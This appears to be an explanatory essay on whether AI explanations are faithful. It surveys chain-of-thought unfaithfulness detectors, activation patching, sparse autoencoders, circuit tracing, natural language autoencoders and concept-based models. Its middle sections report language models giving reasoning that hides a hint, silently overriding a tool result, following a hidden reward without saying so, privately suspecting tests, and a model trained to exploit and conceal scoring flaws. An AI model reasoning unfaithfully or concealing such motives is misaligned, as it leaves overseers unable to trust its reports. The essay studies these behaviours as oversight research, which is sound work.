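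One of the two judges came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The judge that assessed the whole text scored between 42 and 79 out of 100 on F1, a measure that rewards finding the unfaithful cases without flagging too many others. On the general-knowledge questions, it scored 76 for reasoning by Qwen2.5-7B but just over 50 for reasoning by the two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing false reasoning. But F1 also tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful cases. On the mathematics questions, for example, random guessing scored 41 for Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning and 10 for GPT-4o-mini's.

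### Detectors that mostly find wrong answers

AUROC avoids that problem. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unfaithful case higher than a random faithful one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used it in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* to re-analyse a later release of the same dataset, treating right and wrong answers separately.

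| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

About 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers, compared with 29% of the faithful reasoning. A detector that flagged every wrong answer would therefore score a random unfaithful case above a random faithful one 0.69 × 0.71 = 49% of the time, and tie them 42% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.70. No real detector could work this way, because it would need the right answers, but the score is a useful baseline. None of the measures that follow a fixed algorithm exceeded it.

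A judge model detected false written reasoning, but less reliably when the answer was wrong. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question and the reasoning, but not the correct answer, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. Its AUROC was 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones, which means it misranked about a third of the pairs when the answer was wrong. For each of the four models separately, its AUROC on wrong answers was between 0.60 and 0.66.

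The algorithmic measures did worse. On right answers, the best three scored between 0.63 and 0.67, two of them only after the researchers reversed them, taking high scores to mean the opposite of what the designers intended. On wrong answers, no algorithmic measure was detectably better than chance, though the samples were small enough that the tests could have missed a weak ability. For instance, the measure based on removing steps scored 0.53 when reversed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.60.

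Whether the written reasoning is faithful also matters most to a developer when the answer is wrong. A faulty step in faithful reasoning shows what to fix, but if the reasoning is unfaithful, the developer may spend weeks correcting a step that had nothing to do with the mistake.

### Why removing steps points the wrong way

The measure that removes steps did worst of all when used as intended, with an AUROC of 0.349. It is supposed to reward reasoning that the answer depends on. For reasoning with $T$ steps that leads to answer $a$, the score is

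$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \bigl| P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i) \bigr| ,$$

and a higher score is meant to indicate more faithful reasoning. Consider two invented models that each give the answer a probability of 0.90 after reading all their steps. One of them really solved the problem. When a step is missing it can work out the answer again from the rest, so the probability falls only to 0.86. The other wrote its steps to justify an answer it couldn't have reached without help. It can't fill the gap, and the probability falls to 0.50. If every step has the same effect, the honest solver scores 0.04 and the rationaliser 0.40.

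The actual averages follow this pattern, but less strongly. Among right answers, faithful reasoning averaged 0.230 and unfaithful reasoning 0.405. An AUROC of 0.349 means that, given one faithful and one unfaithful case, the measure ranks the unfaithful one as more faithful about 65% of the time.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second dataset that needed no human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared the reasoning in these cases with reasoning from problems the model had solved alone, and the measure scored 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. They acknowledge that these scores partly result from how they chose the problems, since a model can be expected to recover from a missing step in a problem it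 can already solve.

The measure may still be right about how much the answer depends on the text, but it is a mistake to treat that dependence as honesty. This also limits the argument that models must put real information into their reasoning when they need it as working memory. A model may write its reasoning to fit a hint and then need that text to reach its answer, and the text can still be misleading about where the answer came from.

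### Testing the measures on edited models

A measure could score low against human labels because the labels are wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead tests the measures on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. It uses two versions of a model that are given different false facts, usually in the prompt. For example, one version treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer, so both answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. Each measure is scored by how often it rates the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would give 0.5.

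The table shows the lowest and highest results for five measures of written reasoning, across two models and four tasks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| Match the attributions for reasoning and answer | 0.318 | 0.939 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations, though never by much, and the difference was significant in only five. The other measures did well in some combinations and worse than guessing in others. On simple facts, filler scored 0.824 for one model and 0.280 for the other. No measure was significantly better than guessing on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, which are the closest to how people use written reasoning.

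Planted ground truth has its own weaknesses. If an edit works, the edited model should predict the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. The edited models nearly always did so for simple facts, but less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries. The 0.939 and 0.318 both come from that task, so they may reflect the edits more than the measure. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote most of the explanations from templates, and the measures generally did worse on explanations that the models wrote themselves.

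Some measures scored almost zero, far worse than guessing, because they give only a yes or a no. The two explanations therefore usually tie, and the researchers didn't count ties as successes. When the filler measure used changes in probability instead of only whether the answer changed, its score on simple facts rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

A third test had a similar result. According to Angdembay and colleagues, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2026) found that measures based on altering the reasoning had AUROCs below 0.5 on cases with constructed ground truth. Since that ground truth didn't come from annotators, their mistakes can't be the only reason these measures do badly.

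### What annotators can know

The judge models' better results depend on the human labels, which nobody has checked against the actual computation of the models being judged. Shen and colleagues say that the real reasoning is unobservable and that their experts relied on visible signs. The two experts agreed closely, with a chance-corrected score of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. This shows that they applied the same guidelines consistently, but not that signs such as skipped steps reliably indicate unfaithful reasoning, since a model could also skip a step because it was easy.

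Experts can recognise a contradiction, like the triangle with two different hypotenuses, but not a flawless argument that a model built backwards from a hint. In one example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a mathematics problem, then switched to B after a hint and wrote a sound-looking derivation that never mentioned the hint. Someone who saw only the second response would have no grounds for calling it unfaithful.

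The experts could probably also see whether each answer was right, which may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning behind wrong ones. The labels have changed between releases too. Shen and colleagues first reported that wrong answers accounted for 52% of the unfaithful reasoning and that 185 unfaithful cases had right answers. Those figures are now 69% and 107. The difference in the judge's performance on right and wrong answers is probably more reliable than either percentage, but nobody can check it on the earlier labels because they are no longer available.

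The judge's 0.782 also calls for caution because the judge and the experts had much the same evidence, a text that either looks like honest reasoning or doesn't. The judge could therefore agree with the experts by sharing their impressions, including the mistaken ones. High agreement would make the judge a useful, less expensive substitute for an expert reader, but it would not show that the judge can detect what happened inside the model.

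Hints provide better evidence because the researchers control the cause. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so even hints can't establish the cause of every answer. When Angdembay and colleagues took the problems that Llama had got right only with a hint and reran them without it, Llama solved 59% of them. In some of those cases, the model may have switched to the right answer by chance, and the reasoning that didn't mention the hint may have been faithful.

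### Probes and the examples that train them

A model's activations may contain evidence of unfaithful reasoning even when the text doesn't. Angdembay and colleagues had two open models read their own finished reasoning and trained linear probes to predict the human labels from the activations. For Llama's wrong answers, where the algorithmic measures had failed, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.67 on cases it hadn't seen. For Qwen's right answers, a probe reached 0.70. The results for Llama's right answers and Qwen's wrong answers were not statistically significant, and probes trained on right answers didn't work on wrong ones, or vice versa. Unfaithful reasoning may therefore take different forms that require different detectors.

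On Llama's wrong answers, the probe and the judge model gave almost unrelated scores, and combining them worked modestly better than using the judge alone. The two methods seem to pick up different signs, though this result comes from only 144 cases. The *FaithCoT-Bench* team has since built a detector based on a model's internal circuits.

Any trained detector needs examples of unfaithful reasoning, and the easiest way to get them is to give a model the answer and ask for a convincing argument. Probes could recognise these arguments in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tried, with scores as high as 0.81. But probes trained on them were no better than chance at finding the reasoning that the experts had called unfaithful. Probes trained on hints that Llama didn't mention worked weakly on its wrong answers, with an average score of 0.616 across the network's layers. A company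 that tested its detector only on requested arguments could therefore report a high score even if the detector fails on the reasoning its users see.

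## Whether looking inside the model settles what is true

The experts who labelled written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful could see only the text. A model's activations are better evidence in one respect, because they are steps in the computation that an explanation should describe. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them all and change them. Some researchers therefore hope to use activations to find out what the network did, then check the explanation against that. But activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so someone has to interpret them first, and that interpretation can also be wrong.

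### Copying activations between runs

Patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. Suppose the lender replaces its points formula with a neural network, and an auditor wants to know where the network represents the postcode.

1. Run the network on a refused applicant, then on an approved applicant who differs only in postcode. Record the activations from both runs.
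2. Run the refused applicant again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those recorded there for the approved applicant.
3. Check the decision. If it changes to an approval, the copied activations carry information that can change the decision. If it doesn't, try another place.

Copying numbers from one run of the network into another gives stronger evidence than a linear probe, because a probe can detect a concept that the network never uses. The network also produced the copied numbers itself, unlike a grey patch placed over part of a photograph, but mixing two runs may still put the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

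A failed patch is hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, describes networks with backup routes, where disabling a component that normally matters changes nothing because another component compensates. Patching can also activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. The results also depend on details of the experiment. Even a successful patch shows only where some information is. The auditor still has to work out what the activations represent.

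### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by storing each feature as a direction, a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

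where each $d_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is how strongly it is present. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero. Neither rewards directions that people can understand. A person or a language model later reads the passages where a feature is most active and gives it a label such as "Texas".

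Circuit tracing connects features into a chain of steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more readable component to imitate part of a language model, then replace that part with it to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. These estimates form a graph from the prompt to the output. One such graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

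The graph describes the replacement model, which may not work like the original, so the researchers swapped Texas for California in the original model and checked that its answer became Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard this as a real test because a false graph would tend to predict effects that the original model doesn't show. They add that the test is only partly independent, since the features the researchers changed still came from the replacement model.

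Features can represent meanings as well as words. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. They activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers also used circuit tracing to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, although it claimed to have carried the one. One path found the last digit, working like a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The other estimated the rough size of the sum. Suppose it narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

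Anthropic suggests that the explanation was false because the model learnt to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without any such guide.

Both methods give the same answers, so changing the question can't easily expose the mistake. Their activations differ, so examining them provides evidence that testing answers doesn't.

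### Comparing the computation with the text

Tracing one prompt is laborious, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector that traces a small circuit for each sentence of written reasoning. To save computation, it traces only a few words per sentence, those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It then builds two maps of the reasoning, one from the circuits and one from the model's average activations while processing each sentence. The further apart the two maps are, the more likely the detector is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

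The researchers tried it on Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning in *FaithCoT-Bench*, the set of examples labelled by experts. The table shows the percentage of cases that each method classified correctly. The last column shows the best result from five tests that alter the reasoning or the answer options and rerun the model.

| Subject | Circuit detector | Judge model reading the text | Best of five altering tests |
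|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 52.9 | 57.5 |
| General knowledge | 78.0 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| Biology | 78.0 | 70.2 | 46.4 |

The detector scored highest in every subject, but it was trained on labels from experts who had seen only the text. Its score therefore measures agreement with those experts and doesn't provide an independent standard. Some of its lead may also come from training on labelled examples, which a prompted judge doesn't need. Detectors trained on one subject often worked on another, except when either subject was mathematics. In most pairings with mathematics, the F1 score was less than half that of a detector trained on the subject being tested.

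An experiment from September 2026 avoids human labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five small open models twice on each question, once answering directly and once after written reasoning. They used one sparse autoencoder to list the features that were active in both runs just as the model was about to answer. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

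$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer with the shared features removed}).$$

Removing the shared features substantially lowered the probability of the answer in many layers, especially the middle and later ones. Removing the same number of other active features changed it very little, so the shared features did support the answer. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-median effect, so a method that only compares the two sets of features could give a misleading result.

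This is good evidence that direct and reasoned answers depend on some of the same features, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Wang and colleagues read the features at the point of answering, not from the sentences of the reasoning, and used only questions where both runs gave the same answer. Some of the shared features may therefore represent only that answer, whatever the reasoning was. The researchers also found features that affected the answer but never appeared in the text.

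### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that produces its interpretation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser $V$, takes an activation $h$ and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. They train both to minimise the average error

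$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2 .$$

The verbaliser writes nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first train it on another Claude model's summaries of passages. During the main training, they penalise it for straying far from the style of those summaries. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what you would get by guessing the average activation every time.

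Anthropic used this on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and several of the findings concern things the model did not mention.

- **A rigged calculator.** Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that instead of the tool's result, and circuit tracing supported this.
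- **Answers in Russian.** An early version sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.
- **Unspoken suspicion.** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations.

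The researchers also edited some descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes to the model's activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would have ended in "rabbit". When they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, and made matching changes such as carrots to cheese, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and had more effect than a random change to the activations. But the model's original behaviour here depended on small details of the set-up.

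### What a good reconstruction proves

The descriptions contain many false statements. For instance, one mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. General themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

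Šekrst and Geld argue that this is a problem with the training target. The description affects the score only through the activation that the reconstructor builds from it, so two descriptions that lead to the same activation get the same score, even if one is false. They imagine an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description could add that the model is deciding to soften bad news, or that it is estimating the reader's social class. If the list of words is enough to identify the activation, neither addition improves the reconstruction, so training does not favor the true one.

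A description can also be true without explaining anything. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps a reader understand how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If both descriptions led to the same activation, they would get equal scores.

Anthropic has some evidence that reconstruction favours true statements, since deleting one from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement on a related subject also did more damage than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to closeness in subject, which often goes with truth but isn't the same thing. The experiment also covered only statements about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

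The evidence of unspoken suspicion has a similar gap. When the researchers made the tests more realistic, the descriptions generally mentioned testing less often, as expected if the model had become less suspicious. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same change would occur if the activations represented only that the prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then checking these by other methods. This worked for the calculator and the Russian answers. Hidden motives are harder to check because the real motive is usually unknown. In one auditing exercise, the researchers did know it, because they had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An automated auditor that could use the descriptions discovered the motive in 12% to 15%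 of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for an auditor without the descriptions.

### Convincing results from random parts

Sparse autoencoders need checking too, because they can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%.

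The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions started at random and could move only a limited distance during training.

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether a feature's label predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
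| Whether one feature can identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Whether edits change one fact and leave others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A score in the third row can be high because, with more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The last row is more worrying for people who rely on interventions, because it shows that changing features can have the intended effect on a model's output even when training had little influence on which features were chosen.

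The directions were less random than "near random" suggests, because they could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that lets a direction that starts at right angles to a feature reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation rebuilt fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, although the score for identifying concepts hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders fail.

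Several explanations might pass even better tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical tasks, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several possible interpretations of a single circuit. Different algorithms also passed the usual intervention tests on the same network. If this happens in a tiny network, finding a circuit that reproduces a large network's behaviour is poor evidence that no other circuit does.

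*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and shows that a probe can use the activations of a network with random weights to detect whether a film review is positive.

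Its remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. If $B$ is the number of copies and $m$ is how many of them score at least as well as the real network, then

$$p = \frac{1+m}{B+1} .$$

A small $p$ means that a random network would rarely do so well. With 20 copies the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't need many copies. The paper tried this with 100 random copies of BERT, an older language model. Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing in every layer of the trained network, but they didn't do significantly better there than on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies significantly only in the middle layers. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn from the words themselves. Comparing the trained network with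 random copies separates this effect from anything the network learnt to compute.

### What an intervention can rule out

Defenders of internal methods can accept all this and still reply that an intervention can show that an account is false, even if several others survive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small example. Suppose the lender's network copies the postcode into two places, A and B, and approves an applicant if either is 1. Disabling either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. An auditor could therefore say that the network uses only A, only B, or both, and each account would predict every ordinary decision.

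Now take an applicant outside the favoured postcode, so that A and B are both 0, and set one of them to 1.

| | Set A to 1 | Set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the network does | approve | approve |
| Prediction if only A matters | approve | refuse |
| Prediction if only B matters | refuse | approve |
| Prediction if both matter | approve | approve |

Only one account remains after the two interventions. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and several may fit every result. Still, if they require an account to predict every result correctly, new interventions can shorten the list of candidates but never lengthen it.

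Researchers could test Claude's claim about carrying the one in this way, by replacing the activations for "6 plus 9" with those for "6 plus 1" and leaving the rest of the computation alone. If the model carries, the answer should be 87, because there is no longer anything to carry. If a separate path keeps the sum between 88 and 97, the answer should be 97, the only number in that range that ends in 7. An answer of 97 would be strong evidence against the model's explanation if controls showed that random changes of the same size don't produce it, even if researchers still disagreed about how the rest of the circuit worked.

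## Whether built-in explanations describe what the model does

To explain an ordinary network, researchers have to find the activations that matter and work out what they represent. The designers of a model with built-in explanations choose the parts that matter before training. In a concept bottleneck, for example, the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", as Koh and colleagues put it. The explanation can still be wrong, because the design guarantees only that a particular number, image patch or word helped to produce the answer, not that people interpret it correctly.

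### Concepts that carry the answer

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to distinguish two species of bird, A and B, which both have red wings. It scores "red wing" at 0.90 for every bird of species A and 0.95 for every bird of species B. Both scores mean yes, so the concept is always correct. But the part of the network that predicts the species can put the boundary at 0.925 and get every species right. The explanation would then be "red wing", even though both species have red wings. This is called leakage, because the score contains information beyond whether the wing is red. Leakage also means that correcting a score can make the prediction wrong. If an expert raises the score of a species A bird from 0.90 to 1 because its wing is plainly red, the prediction changes to species B.

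Training both parts of the network together encourages concept scores to carry extra information, because it rewards any score that improves the final answer. Margeloiu trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using just one of the usual ten concepts. The true value of a single concept predicts the grade with a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a model with all ten concepts, so each score must have contained a lot of information about the knee besides its named concept.

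Margeloiu's other evidence is weaker because it relies on heatmaps that may themselves be wrong. The heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. But they were made with gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and none of these methods beat random choice when Hooker and colleagues tested them on photographs.

Leakage can occur even if the concept scores are trained without using the final answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell from those scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no help. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared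 with 50% for guessing. The score for "is a 4" varied with the digit's shape, which gives some information about which digit it is.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of the numbers. Those two settle the answer when they have the same sign, but otherwise it depends on the third. A network that received the two true values had an AUROC of 0.875, the best possible with that information. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number. Adding an extra, unnamed score for the missing concept didn't reliably help, because it often didn't match that concept.

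### Measuring leakage

Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, since the "red wing" model gets every concept and every species right. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead measure how much more a concept's score reveals about the answer than its true value does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

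Here $c_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's score for it, and $y$ is the answer. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once you know the value or the score. If species A and B are equally common, knowing that a bird has red wings removes none of the uncertainty, but knowing whether the score is 0.90 or 0.95 removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

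The researchers compared two models that were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the answers. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true values, but the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response to correct values as proof of leakage, but they warn that a good response doesn't rule it out. In some designs that represent each concept with a long list of numbers, models with more leakage can even respond better.

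### Repairs and their price

One fix is to train the predictor on the true concept values, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. Margeloiu thinks this may be the only version of the design that works as intended. With all ten concepts, training this way raised the error on the knee X-rays only from 0.42 to 0.44.

Another fix is to pass on only a yes or a no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Ordinary scores still gave high accuracy, but yes/no values brought it down to about 50%, as they should. A plain yes or no doesn't show how sure the model is, so the paper's method makes each decision several times with random variations in the network and averages the results, which preserves some information about uncertainty.

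Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that yes/no values solve the problem completely. They found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, made by dividing the data at random, could together capture a surprising amount of information about the inputs. Ten yes/no values can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of input, so a combination can reveal much more than any one concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a training penalty that pushes each score to keep only the information relevant to its concept.

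When the list of concepts is incomplete, removing leakage also removes information the model needs. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. A leaky model might store signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrected the grade could unknowingly change that information too. A model with no leakage would have to recommend treatment without information about spread.

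*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. It compares two models that identify birds using 22 named concepts. The model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. The other, which also had a side channel of 500 unnamed activations, was right 73.3% of the time, and its concept scores were almost as accurate.

The danger of a side channel is that the predictor may come to rely on it and stop responding when someone corrects a concept. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss,

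$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\bigr)\bigr],$$

which penalises wrong answers that the model gives after all its concept scores have the true values $c$. This made the model with the side channel respond well to corrections. The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights in the final step were the same in both. The figure was 4.5 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points, and 2.0 for a side-channel model trained without the extra loss.

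This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make a model unresponsive. But comparing the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, and most of the gain in accuracy presumably came from the unnamed activations. An explanation that listed only the concepts would often omit something decisive. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. That is true of explaining why a bird belongs to a species, but the leak-free model's concepts are enough to explain why the model gave its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

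A developer with an incomplete list of concepts therefore has to choose between better answers with partial explanations and worse answers with fuller ones. If they choose better answers, it is safer to send the extra information through a side channel than to let it leak into the concepts, because the explanation can then show how much of the answer came from unnamed sources, as with Guide Labs' residual.

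### Parts that look alike only to the network

When a prototype network matches a woodpecker's head with one in a training picture, people naturally assume it did so because the heads look alike. Chen and colleagues, who designed the network, found that the image patches closest to a prototype generally shared a meaning. For one prototype, they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment. They changed the pixels of a photograph by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but matched the stomach in the altered one with an even higher score. The network still identified the species correctly. With one version of the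 network, the researchers could move at least one of the top five matches in 99.5% of the photographs they tried. Training on deliberately altered images reduced this to 34%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%.

Changes like these don't happen by accident, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if they came from different sources. The network identified 80% of the test birds when those species' test photographs were also compressed, but only 45% when none were. Match scores also fell sharply in the uncompressed photographs, although the birds looked the same. The network had evidently learnt to use traces of compression, but its explanations showed only pairs of similar-looking birds.

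Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, raised accuracy on uncompressed photographs to 76% and made the match scores steadier, though it didn't fully solve the problem. This fix takes little effort, but developers have to suspect that compression is the problem before they can use it. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes without rejecting them altogether.

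In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied what people conclude from such explanations. In 19 experiments with 50 participants each, they tested GradCAM, which is post-hoc, and three networks with built-in explanations: ProtoPNet, the network by Chen and colleagues; ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of an image. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the answer they thought was right. The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only birds that the model had identified correctly.

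| Explanation | Wrong predictions that participants believed | Right answer chosen out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet heatmap | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The built-in explanations did slightly better in the first task but worse in the second, where guessing would score 25%. Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06.

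The comparison isn't entirely fair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the experiments hid the networks' match scores, presented prototypes differently from how the networks use them, and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. Also, most participants weren't bird experts. Still, people judging matches by eye apparently can't tell why the network scored one match higher than another.

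### Words that work as a code

Text models that predict from a short excerpt can have a similar problem. Suppose the selector, which chooses the excerpt, reads a whole film review but can pass on only one word. It passes on "the" if the review is favourable and "film" if it isn't.

| Review | Word passed on | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The film dazzled | the | favourable |
| The film dragged | film | unfavourable |

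If the predictor learns this code, it will always be right, and the explanation will correctly show the only word it saw. But both reviews contain both words, so only the selector's choice of word gives information about the verdict. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls this an encoding explanation because it predicts the answer better than the values it contains should allow.

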